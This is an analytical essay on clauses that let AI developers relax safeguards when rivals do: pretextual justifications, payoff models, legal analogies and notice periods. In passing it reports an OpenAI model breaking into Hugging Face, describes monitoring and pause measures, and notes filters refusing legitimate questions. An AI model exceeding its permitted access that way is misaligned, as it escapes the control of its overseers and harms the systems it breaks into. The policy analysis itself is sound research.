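Suppose developer A announces that developer B's new model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and switches off its own filter. In fact, B's model refuses such questions. A's excuse is therefore false, and testers with an account on B's service could probably discover this within days. A may have made an honest mistake, perhaps because it tested a version that B has since repaired. The clause still doesn't allow A to relax its safeguards, and A should switch the filter back on, but it deserves a much lighter penalty than a developer that knew the truth or never ran a test.

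Now suppose B did release an unprotected model, but A had already decided to drop its filter. A's executives approved the change in March, B released its model in April, and A announced in May that B had left it no choice. What A says about B is true, but its justification is still a pretext, because A would have dropped its filter even if B had kept one.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar sequence of events in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal records that the lawsuit forced the government to release showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had then looked for a department willing to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived"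 and sent the decision back, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question. The official explanation would have been hard to fault without those records.

Motives are often mixed. If A had wanted for months to drop its filter and win customers, but would not have done so without B's release, then the invocation is not a pretext, even though A also profits.

If B's model is available anyway, A's motive hardly affects the immediate danger, since A adds the same small risk whatever its reasons. But knowing the motive helps people predict what A will do next, because a developer that decided to relax its safeguards before its rival acted may well decide the same way when no rival has done anything. Lawmakers could still reasonably limit a ban to false statements about rivals, because proving a motive requires subpoenas and often takes years.

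In the last case, B's conduct is unclear. B's model refuses most questions about pathogens, but one outside team gets past the refusals in an hour and another fails after a week. B says its staff watch for such attempts, but nobody outside B can confirm this. Whether A may relax its safeguards depends on how its clause defines the condition. OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation, so if A's clause has similar wording and A is only 60 percent sure that B's protection is inadequate, the condition has not been met. If A goes ahead anyway, its invocation is pretextual even if B's protection later turns out to be worthless. Under a clause that requires only a reasonable belief, the same evidence might be enough. Under either clause, A would mislead people if it presented its 60 percent as a certainty. A dishonest developer can exploit unclear cases by dismissing any later finding against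 it as a difference of opinion.

### When a false excuse pays

Suppose A's claim about B is false, and that A gains 100 by relaxing its safeguards but loses 400 if the false claim is exposed. If A says only that it is adjusting its safeguards because of a competitor, outsiders have little to examine, and the chance of exposure may be as low as, say, 0.1. A's expected loss is then 0.1 × 400 = 40, which is less than the gain of 100, so A can expect to benefit from the false excuse.

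A rule could instead require A to name B's model, describe the missing safeguard and publish the tests it ran. Independent laboratories and B's own engineers could then repeat the tests. If this raises the chance of exposure to 0.4, the expected loss is 160, and A does better by keeping its safeguards.

This calculation assumes that exposure hurts A as much as before. But the reason A gave may affect how people judge A afterwards. Some will remember that B's model did have weaknesses, or feel that any company would have done the same under pressure. If the audience accepts "a rival did it" and the loss falls to 100, the expected loss returns to 40 and A again gains from the excuse.

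| A's false claim | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Gain minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| Checkable | 0.4 | 400 | 160 | −60 |
| Checkable, but the audience accepts the excuse | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

With a 0.4 chance of exposure, the loss must stay above 250 to deter A. A duty to justify can therefore still deter A after some forgiveness. But if the loss falls to 100, better tests cannot restore deterrence, because even if exposure were certain, A would lose no more than it had gained.

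The economics paper *Justifying Dissent* (2023) describes a person who opposes cutting police budgets but stays quiet because others might take the opinion as a sign of racial intolerance. If a credible study then suggests that cuts would increase violent crime, the person can cite it when speaking up, even if it didn't change their mind. Listeners can no longer infer the motive from the opinion, which the paper calls "signal-jamming". B's release of an unprotected model would give A a similar excuse. If A had dropped its filter before the release, everyone would have assumed it did so for money. Afterwards, A can cite the release as a respectable reason, whether or not it is the real one.

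C and D also have to decide how far to trust a claim that nobody has exposed as false. Suppose that they initially consider A's claim as likely to be true as false, and that outsiders expose 40 percent of false claims and never discredit a true one. Of 100 such claims, 50 are true, and 30 of the 50 false ones escape exposure. A claim that has survived therefore has a 50 in 80 chance of being true, or about 63 percent, which is a weak reason for C and D to drop their own safeguards. They could trust a declaration much more if they knew that A had nothing to gain by lying.

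### How readily people accept a reason

*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) tested whether a leader can escape audience costs by citing new information. As in Tomz's experiments, people read about a president who threatened to use force against an invading country and then did not. Some also read that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 percent approved of this president, compared with 33 percent for a president who had never entered the conflict. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the new information removed the penalty for backing down but did not create a reward.

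Levy and colleagues used the same wording in their own survey of 2,226 people, recruited online in the summer of 2014, and found an even larger effect.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out after new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
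| Promised to stay out, then used force after new information | 51% |

An empty threat carried a penalty of 22 points without new information and a bonus of 14 points with it. A broken promise to stay out is closer to a developer breaking its promise. The penalty for that was 12 points without new information and 2 points with it, and the 2-point penalty could be due to chance.

The wording combined new intelligence with the backing of experts. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two separately and found that each reduced the penalty, with new intelligence working slightly better. They also asked people who hadn't been told of any new information whether the president had probably received some. The share who thought so was 8 percentage points higher when the president had broken a promise to stay out than when the president had dropped a threat. If customers think about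 developers in the same way, some will excuse a company by assuming it has new information, even before it claims to.

The excuse doesn't need much content either. *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Donald Trump could reduce the political damage from backing down by saying it was in America's interest, and that this worked even among Democrats. Nobody can test such a claim. If a developer can get most of the forgiveness with a sentence about competition, it has no reason to volunteer details an outsider could refute, so a rule would have to require them.

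These surveys probably overstate how much an excuse helps in practice. Levy and colleagues presented the new information as fact, and no one in the story disputed it. A real developer would face an angry rival and sceptical reporters. *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (Robison, 2021) tested the effect of such critics in three experiments on politicians. In one of them, 1,816 people read about a state legislator who had voted to cut school funding in their own district. Some read only the legislator's explanation that the change would make funding fairer across the state. Others also read a suggestion from teachers, non-partisan experts or the opposing party that the legislator's campaign donors stood to benefit.

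The other experiments covered a vote that raised electricity prices and changes of position by two real senators, Kirsten Gillibrand on guns and Bob Corker on taxes. An explanation alone improved the politician's rating in two of the four cases. When a critic suggested a selfish motive, the rating was lower than with the explanation alone in all four cases, and lower than with no explanation in three.

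Even criticism from people with an obvious interest left ratings about where they would have been without any explanation. In the electricity story, for example, one version of the critic was a city councillor who was losing to the politician in a primary election. B would have an equally obvious interest in attacking A, but people might still listen, and the charge that a company acted for money is easy to believe.

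An explanation can also work by persuading people that the new position is right, as Robison argues in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*. A developer might convince security experts that its filter no longer protected anyone. They would then approve of the relaxation on its merits, and accusations of greed would probably bother them less.

### When a truthful developer is deterred

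The critics in Robison's experiments insinuated a selfish motive without proving one. The same insinuation would hurt a developer even if its account of its rival were accurate. Outsiders might also wrongly conclude that a truthful developer had lied. For example, B might install the missing filter overnight, so that testers find nothing wrong the next morning, or block A's testers from its service and then deny everything.

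Let q be the chance that outsiders wrongly discredit a true claim and p the chance that they expose a false one. G is the gain from relaxing, L the loss if people believe that A lied, and k the cost of preparing the justification, which A bears either way. A rule deters the liar and leaves the truthful developer free to act only if:

k + qL < G < k + pL

Suppose the justification costs 20 and a developer also risks losing 400 (L), with a probability of 0.1 (q) if it is truthful and 0.4 (p) if it is lying. The truthful developer then expects to lose 60 and the liar 180. Either would gain 100 by relaxing its safeguards, so only the truthful developer does so, as the rule intends. If q rises to 0.25, the truthful developer expects to lose 120 and keeps its safeguards too.

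Heavier punishment does not solve this problem. If lawmakers raised L to 1,000 and q stayed at 0.1, the truthful developer would again expect to lose 120. Better evidence helps because it both raises p and lowers q. A could have an independent laboratory repeat its tests before the announcement and keep dated records of the results, so that an overnight repair by B would not make A look like a liar.

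People can disagree about how bad it would be to deter truthful developers. The safeguard stays in place, so the public loses little, whether or not the safeguard was doing any good. The developer loses sales to a less careful rival, and customers put up with a filter that refuses legitimate questions. Someone mainly worried about cascades may find these losses acceptable. But a developer that expects trouble even for honest use of its exit clause has less reason to make strong promises, or may relax its safeguards without declaring it.

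### Company codes: comply or explain

Britain's code of good practice for listed companies grew out of the Cadbury Report of 1992 and requires them to "comply or explain". A company may depart from a provision, such as the one that separates the jobs of chair and chief executive, if it tells shareholders why.

Many of the explanations companies give for departing from governance codes have been poor. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies over the period 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations that could have applied to any company. In a 2009 study for the European Commission, the consultancy RiskMetrics found that companies did not adequately explain more than 60 percent of their departures from national codes. In some cases, they stated only that they had departed from the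 code.

Investors were partly to blame. *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) found signs that shareholders tolerated departures as long as the share price did well. If investors in AI developers behave the same way, they will scrutinize a company's justifications least when it is growing fastest.

Arcot and Bruno reported more encouraging results in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), which examined how informative the explanations were. British companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons performed better than all the others, including those that simply complied. This suggests that a careful reader can learn something from the quality of an explanation, and that departing from a code for honest reasons may do no harm.

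An explanation also gives shareholders something to bargain over. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. Large investors objected in public. The company wrote to shareholders with its reasons. It also offered an end date for the arrangement and a yearly vote on Rose until then.

In 2012 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the British code, said that a company explaining a departure from it should describe the background, give a clear rationale, say what it is doing about any added risk and, if the departure is temporary, say when it expects to comply again. OpenAI's clause requires much less. The company does not have to say how long the lower safeguards will last or what would make it restore them.

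### Human rights: notices of derogation

Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may suspend, or "derogate from", some of its obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, such as the ban on torture. It must immediately inform the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and must tell them when the suspension ends. Like OpenAI's acknowledgement, the notice comes with no waiting period.

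During the pandemic, governments around the world closed borders and confined people to their homes, but only around two dozen of the more than 170 parties sent the required notice. In April 2020, the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the covenant, complained that several countries had taken measures that seriously affected rights without notifying anyone.

A government that sent no notice was not always in breach. The covenant allows ordinary limits on some rights, including freedom of movement, to protect public health, and the committee told governments not to derogate if such limits were enough. A government could therefore impose a lockdown, call it an ordinary limit and send no notice. A developer could also avoid giving notice if it can treat weaker safeguards as part of its routine assessment of a new model, as OpenAI's framework seems to allow.

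The countries that send notices differ systematically from those that don't. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) examines derogations from 1976 to 2007 and argues that governments use them to gain time and legal room from their own voters and courts, while signalling that the suspension is lawful and temporary. Governments that face no such pressure have less need to explain themselves. A count of notices would therefore make some fairly accountable governments look like the worst offenders, and a count of declarations by AI developers could mislead in the same way.

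A court can sometimes identify a weak justification without disputing the emergency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions, partly because the government was leaving British suspects free even though some of them posed the same kind of threat. If the measure had been necessary, the government would have needed it for both groups. Similarly, if B's unprotected model has made A's filter pointless, outsiders could ask why A removed the filter only for its largest customers.

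### Trade: the security exception

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia relied on this exception to defend its 2016 restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the wording left everything to its own judgment and that a WTO panel had no authority to review the matter.

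The panel disagreed in April 2019, although Russia won the case. It held that the existence of an emergency is an objective fact that the panel could determine for itself, and found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014. A member may judge for itself what its security requires, but it must act in good faith and may not present a trade interest as a security interest. The member must describe its security interest well enough to show that it is genuine, and must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. The measure must also have some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia had said very little about its interests, but the panel considered that sufficient because there was a conflict on Russia's border.

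Later panels found that some governments had failed these tests. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no connection between that emergency and the Saudi failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's sports channels. In December 2022, panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions and kept the tariffs. A ruling has little effect if the losing party can ignore it and its audience at home does not care.

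The 2019 panel's approach would suit a competitor-conditional clause rather well. Outsiders would decide for themselves whether the competitor had released an unprotected model. They would leave the developer some room to judge how to respond, but would check that its response was related to the competitor's release. A developer that dropped its protection against hackers because a rival had no filter for questions about pathogens would fail that check, whatever its motives. A developer would have to give more detail when the case was unclear than when anyone could download and try the competitor's model.

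### Which of the developers' reasons could outsiders refute?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said what they would publish. Some of it concerns facts that others can observe, and some concerns the company's own judgment.

| Claim | Who would make it | Evidence available to outsiders | Could they refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's released model has dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tests on the model | Often |
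| A rival has an unreleased system of this kind | OpenAI, Anthropic | Leaks and the rival's own statements | Rarely |
| The rival's model has no effective misuse filter | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same dangerous questions, put to the model | Yes |
| The rival has weak monitoring or security | OpenAI, Anthropic | The rival's internal records | Only the rival or an auditor could |
| OpenAI's remaining safeguards are more protective | OpenAI | Side-by-side tests of filters, but not of internal controls | In part |
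| The overall risk will not rise meaningfully | OpenAI | Expert argument | No |
| How the comparison with rivals affected the risk assessment | Anthropic | Internal records | No |
| Keeping the model available brings benefits | Anthropic | Expert argument | Hardly |
| The company has warned the public and encouraged regulation | Anthropic | Speeches, publications and lobbying records | Yes |

Testing a rival's capabilities is harder than testing one's own. OpenAI evaluates its own models in versions that almost never refuse, because refusals would hide what a model can do. It cannot get such a version of B's model unless B has published the weights. Tests through B's public service may therefore understate the danger if B's filters work, but they show much more if B has no filters. This helps a developer with a genuine case, because the most careless rivals are the easiest to expose.

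Checking whether a model has reached a threshold can take a lot of work. A convincing test of whether B's model has reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology might need a controlled trial with dozens of volunteers. The clause also depends on the claim that the model has no filter, which takes far less time to check.

Some of the best evidence is too dangerous to publish, since the clearest proof that B's model gives usable instructions for a weapon would be the instructions themselves. A could give the full results to a government institute and publish only its verdict, but readers would then have to trust the institute. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact its disclosures for reasons of safety or intellectual property. Redacting for safety is easy to defend here, but redacting for intellectual property would let the company withhold much of what a critic would need to check the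 justification.

The claim that overall risk will hardly rise matters most to the public and is the hardest for outsiders to refute. OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase, so an expert could call the reasoning weak but could not disprove the claim with a test. OpenAI could partly fix this by publishing a prediction, for example that its monitoring will find no more than a certain number of serious misuse attempts per month. People could then check later whether the prediction was right.

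Anthropic's list covers more of the company's reasoning than OpenAI's does, but much of it concerns how Anthropic weighed different considerations. A reader could show that the company had made a false statement about a competitor's filters, but it would be almost impossible to show that the comparison had played a larger part in the decision than the report admitted. Identifying a developer that had already made up its mind would depend on showing this.

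### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's clause

Critics attacked OpenAI's competitor clause as soon as it appeared, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions and expected a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark said such a race was already speeding up.

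Goldman and Kahn described the clause without mentioning its conditions about overall risk, public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival. Most people who heard of the clause through the press would therefore have known that OpenAI could relax its safeguards, but not what it had promised to do first, so they could hardly have held the company to those conditions later.

Others saw merit in the clause. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that it creates good incentives if everyone can agree on what counts as dangerous, since a reckless company would gain less from going first and OpenAI would have to draw attention to that company's behaviour. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a discussion site, called the clause good because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if they ever were. The post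 doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but considered a promise to say so publicly and share evidence better than no promise.

The two sides compared the clause with different alternatives. Marcus and Tegmark compared it with a firm commitment to keep dangerous models off the market. The post described the framework as too weak to constrain OpenAI with or without the clause. thezvi also doubted that the framework bound the company, since OpenAI's leadership can revise it at any time. If OpenAI would have kept an unconditional promise under pressure, the critics are right that the clause weakened the framework. If OpenAI would have rewritten or ignored the promise, the clause at least added a duty to announce the change. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment ten months later, which fits the second possibility better, though it concerns a different company.

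Even thezvi, who defended the clause, thought it would be easy to use as an excuse when it did not apply, especially if the competitor was well behind. The wording allows this. If B's model has just passed the High threshold and A's is far beyond it, A could still cite B because both models have High capability, even though removing the filter from A's model would add a great deal of risk. thezvi also thought OpenAI would probably be wise to keep its precautions in its own interest, however recklessly others behaved, and wanted it to show a solid business case for dropping them.

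He proposed that OpenAI should have to name the other company and explain exactly what it was doing that OpenAI had promised not to do, and why this raised the risk so much. That would make a vague excuse checkable, and might raise the chance of exposure from about 0.1 towards 0.4. He also wanted a stricter test for staying "more protective". OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's, and its precautions should include everything the rival does and more, in the view of a trusted third party.

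Without such a test, two developers could each use the other's weaknesses to justify relaxing safeguards. Suppose A has strong filters but lets anyone open an account, while B has weak filters but checks every customer's identity. A could point to B's filters and B could point to A's open accounts, each claiming to be the safer company. Under thezvi's proposal, neither could relax on these grounds, because neither has all of the other's precautions. The drawback is that a developer with much better protection overall couldn't relax either if it lacked one minor measure that its rival had.

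A third party would need time to make that comparison. If A is allowed to switch off its filter on the day it announces the reason, people will start using the unfiltered model before the third party reaches a verdict, and A will have collected part of its 100 even if the verdict goes against it.

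## How a notice period could stop a chain of relaxations

If A has to wait thirty days after its announcement, the third party can finish its comparison before anyone uses the unfiltered model. Each day of waiting also makes relaxing slightly less profitable for A. B can use the time to add the missing safeguard or to show that it was never missing, but it benefits only if the wait is long enough for it to finish.

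### What waiting does to A's gain

Relaxing its safeguards is worth 100 to A because A can win customers before its competitors offer something similar. If this advantage lasts 90 days, until a competitor releases its next model, and A earns the same amount each day, thirty days' notice uses up a third of the advantage and reduces A's gain from 100 to 67. A still loses 400 if outsiders expose a false claim. With notice, A therefore does better by keeping its safeguards if the chance of exposure is above 0.17, compared with 0.25 without notice.

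More generally, if the notice period lasts T days and the advantage would have lasted W days, A keeps its safeguards when:

G × (1 − T/W) < p × L

Here G is the gain without any notice, p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss that follows exposure. The chance of exposure needed to deter a lie falls a little further if the rule cancels a relaxation whose justification is shown to be false during the notice period, because a developer that lies then gains the 67 only if nobody exposes it in time. If all exposures happen within the thirty days, a chance of about 0.14 is enough to deter A.

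A notice period is less effective against a vague excuse, which outsiders expose only one time in ten. A's expected loss is then 40, and its gain doesn't fall below 40 until the notice period reaches 54 days. Lawmakers could not simply choose a period that long, because honest developers have to wait too. It would deter the truthful developer in the earlier example, whose gain drops below its expected loss of 60 after 36 days.

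An advantage of about 90 days is realistic. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Thirty days would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead over Chinese models, so a wait that hurts A against C may matter much less against a Chinese company.

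The gain shrinks only if A's advantage ends on a fixed date. If A can start 30 days late and still enjoy the full 90 days, it loses almost nothing. At 5 percent annual interest, a gain of 100 is worth only about 0.4 less if it arrives a month late. A developer that wants to dismiss its review team for good, and save the salaries for years, is in roughly this position. Notice would barely reduce its incentive, and the case for making it wait would depend on what others could do during the notice period.

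### How long B needs

The notice period must be long enough for B to learn what is wrong, decide what to do about it and carry out the repair. Suppose B needs 3 days to reproduce A's tests, 7 days for its managers to agree on a response and 14 days to build and test a filter, or 24 days in total. A 14-day notice period would be too short because A would relax its safeguards 10 days before B was ready. A 30-day period could work, and would leave 6 days for A or an independent laboratory to check the repair.

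B can learn this quickly only if A publishes a detailed justification. If A declares only that a competitor lacks adequate safeguards, B might search for ten days before finding the gap. The total would then be 31 days, one more than the rule allows. A detailed justification therefore reduces the notice B needs.

Seven days may be too few for a company with several layers of approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI concluded on August 7, 2026, that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but did not formally designate it until September 1. It started adding protections between those dates, so a company can act before it has settled how to classify a model. But B would be acting on a rival's accusation, which its managers would probably trust less than their own tests.

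If A's accusation is false, B has nothing to repair, but it still needs an outside laboratory to confirm that the filter works because A's customers have little reason to believe B. Getting that confirmation could easily take two weeks if the laboratory has to negotiate access first.

B cannot repair a model whose weights it has published, however long the notice period, because releasing a safer successor would not remove the first model from circulation. The notice period could still give companies and hospitals time to prepare for more attacks.

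### How long recent repairs took

The fourteen days for the repair is an assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 so they could improve their safeguards, and their timetables give some idea of how long a repair might realistically take.

After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited and more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Two weeks was enough for only part of the work. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number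 of other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from September 20 to October 1, which is eleven days.

Anthropic expected to need more time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November the company announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training, until at least January 2027. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If B needed six weeks to fix similar weaknesses, plus 3 days to learn and 7 to decide, the total would be 52 days. A thirty-day rule might then give B enough time to add a missing filter but not to fix weak security.

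These cases are only a rough guide. Both companies were working on their own research systems and could choose when to resume, whereas B would be repairing a product in use, under public accusation and against a deadline. A filter for a released model might be quicker to build than a secure research environment, but a smaller rival would have fewer engineers to build it.

Stopping a dangerous activity takes much less time than making it safe. OpenAI's new monitoring system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they have to pause the training run or test (Fortune, 2026). B could similarly take its model offline, or limit it to customers it has checked, while it builds the filter. If the rule treated such a suspension as a repair, B would need only the 10 days for learning and deciding, and even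 a 14-day notice could be long enough. But B would lose sales during the suspension, so it might prefer to keep the model fully available and accept the risk.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a fixed waiting period. According to Lotz, after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve future models. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The wait applies whatever competitors do and whether or not a safeguard is relaxed. Still, it suggests that a frontier developer can accept a fixed delay when speed is valuable.

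### Four developers under three rules

How far a relaxation spreads depends on what C and D may cite as a reason to follow. Suppose B has released a model that answers dangerous questions about pathogens, and A responds on day 0. The clauses in C's and D's frameworks apply only to rivals with very large numbers of users, which A has and B doesn't. C and D therefore cannot cite B, but they can cite A once it gives them grounds. Both want to relax as soon as they are allowed to, and each needs a day to react to an announcement. If B makes a repair, it will be ready on day 24.

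| Rule | If B does nothing | If B repairs its model by day 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | A relaxes on day 0, C and D on day 1 | All three have already relaxed |
| 30 days' notice, and another developer's notice is sufficient grounds | All three relax at about day 30 | A stops; C and D stop only if the rule checks their grounds again |
| 30 days' notice, and only a relaxation in force is sufficient grounds | A relaxes at day 30, C and D at about day 60 | Nobody relaxes |

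Without notice, B's repair comes too late to stop A and C from removing their filters, and it may not persuade them to restore them. A's original reason has gone, but A can now point out that C has no filter, and C can say the same about A, so each has a truthful reason to stay without one. They could restore their filters together, but someone would have to organise that.

If C and D can act on A's notice alone, they file their own notices on day 1, and their waiting periods run almost at the same time as A's. B still has 24 days to repair its model. When it does, A's relaxation lapses, assuming the rule provides for this. C and D cited only A's plan, so their grounds disappear too. But if nobody checks those grounds again after thirty days, C and D could switch off their filters in response to a step that A never took. A could then file a new notice citing them.

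If only a relaxation in force counts, C and D have to wait until A's filter is off. Their thirty-day notice periods start then, which gives B a second chance. Say B finishes its repair on day 45, too late to stop A. If the rule makes A restore its filter within five days of the repair, the filter is back on by day 50, ten days before C and D could have relaxed.

The drawback is that C and D must compete for thirty days against A while it has no filters. If the advantage lasts 90 days, thirty days is a third of its value. Developers would have a reason to file first, perhaps on weak evidence. A cautious executive might keep a notice pending at all times so that the company could relax its safeguards whenever it liked. A rule could limit this by requiring each notice to name a specific model and gap, and by making the notice expire if the developer doesn't use it within a few weeks. The version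 that accepts a rival's notice as grounds gives the first filer much less of a head start, which is probably the best argument for it.

The extra thirty days also depend on the assumption that C and D cannot cite B. If their clauses also covered B, both could file on day 1 and relax at about day 31, even under the strictest rule in the table. Notice slows a chain in which each developer reacts to the one before, but it does not spread out the relaxations of developers that all react to the same reckless release. In that case, the outcome depends on whether B makes the repair in time.

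The rule is most useful when A's claim about B is false. With no notice, A switches off its filter on day 0 and C can truthfully cite A the next day, even if a laboratory clears B two weeks later. With a notice period, and if developers can cite only relaxations already in force, the laboratory clears B while all four models still have their filters.

The companies' clauses differ on when a rival's conduct permits them to relax their safeguards. Footnote 17 of Anthropic's former policy also covered a rival that was only "on track" to pass a capability threshold. A developer with a clause like that could arguably treat A's notice as sufficient, because A has announced what it is about to do. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that the rival has already acted, so A's notice is not enough while its safeguards are still in place. But the clause does not make OpenAI wait after that confirmation.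 If C were OpenAI and no law required it to wait, it could relax on day 30 along with A, or as soon afterwards as it could confirm what A had done.

The same problem arises if D is based in a country without a notice rule. D would learn on day 0 that A planned to drop its filter on day 30, and could drop its own first.

### How notice can backfire

C and D might use the thirty days to prepare to relax their own safeguards. They could build unfiltered versions of their models, promise them to customers and move their reviewers to other teams. If B then repaired its model on day 24, both companies would have to abandon that work, and their sales staff would argue for finding another reason to go ahead. A duty to declare relaxations would not reveal this preparation, because it is not itself a relaxation.

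A notice can also lead competitors to rush. C might bring forward its next release to sign up customers before A's unfiltered model arrives, and cut its testing from six weeks to three. If C never promised a minimum amount of testing, it would not have to declare the cut. A's notice could then expose the public to a badly tested model from C, even if A later called off its relaxation.

How quickly companies would react to a mere notice is uncertain. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) discusses the reverse situation, in which one company stops frontier training and resumes if its rivals do not stop too. Irving argues that companies would find such a conditional pause no easier to agree to than an unconditional one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' plans, which companies tend not to do. If Irving is right, C and D may be slow to relax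 in response to a notice that A could still withdraw, but B may be equally slow to spend money on a repair because of something A might do next month.

Anthropic's behaviour after OpenAI's slowdown in August somewhat supports this. Anthropic saw no need to follow at the time, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reported, and announced its own delay 104 days after OpenAI's announcement. Amodei described the delay as a proactive decision to meet a higher standard, so it may not have been a response to OpenAI. If it was, it took more than three times as long as a thirty-day notice period. However, OpenAI was setting an example, while A would be threatening to take B's customers, so B might react faster.

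### What B has to want

Giving notice cannot persuade a rival that is content with the current situation. Suppose B earns an extra 50 from having no filter while A keeps one, because some customers prefer a model that never refuses. If A relaxes too, B loses its advantage with those customers, and both companies face more misuse, lawsuits and pressure from regulators. This leaves B 30 worse off than if both had filters. Adding a filter would cost B 10.

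Before A's notice, B has no reason to add a filter, because it would give up 50 by doing so. After the notice, B will soon lose the 50 whatever it does. It can pay 10 to keep both companies protected, or do nothing and end up 30 worse off, so it adds the filter. If B would instead be 5 better off in a market without filters, perhaps because it saves on staff and other people suffer most of the harm, it does nothing. The notice therefore works only if B prefers a market in which both companies have the safeguard to one in which neither does, and by more than it costs B to add the safeguard.

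B must also believe that A will relax if B does nothing, and will stop if B makes the repair. If B thinks A is bluffing, it can wait and keep its 50. If B thinks A has already decided to relax and is using B as a pretext, B will expect to lose 10 on a repair that prevents nothing. Even a suspicious B would have a reason to make the repair if a clause automatically cancelled A's relaxation once a laboratory confirmed it.

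A company that overlooked the gap, or left it for later because it was short of engineers, probably meets these conditions. It wants to be seen as responsible and may welcome a precise description of the fault. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition for staff pushes companies in this direction. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down, and says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but B would have reason to worry if its best candidates started citing its missing filter when they turned down its offers.

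If B advertises the absence of filters, or publishes its weights on principle, it is unlikely to change its mind in thirty days, so A's reason for the relaxation would probably remain. B might even welcome the relaxation, because journalists and regulators could no longer contrast its lack of a filter with A's filter. Notice would still give regulators thirty days to act, and give C and D time to decide not to follow A.

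### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

B would have less room to argue about its obligations if all four developers had agreed on the same rules beforehand. OpenAI has begun to propose something like this. It had already promised in a policy statement to build voluntary industry standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. In September 2026, Sam Altman told staff about a possible joint voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors might be difficult.

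*People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, set out a more specific plan on November 30. It proposes limits on how capable AI can become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that cautious developers fall behind without shared rules.

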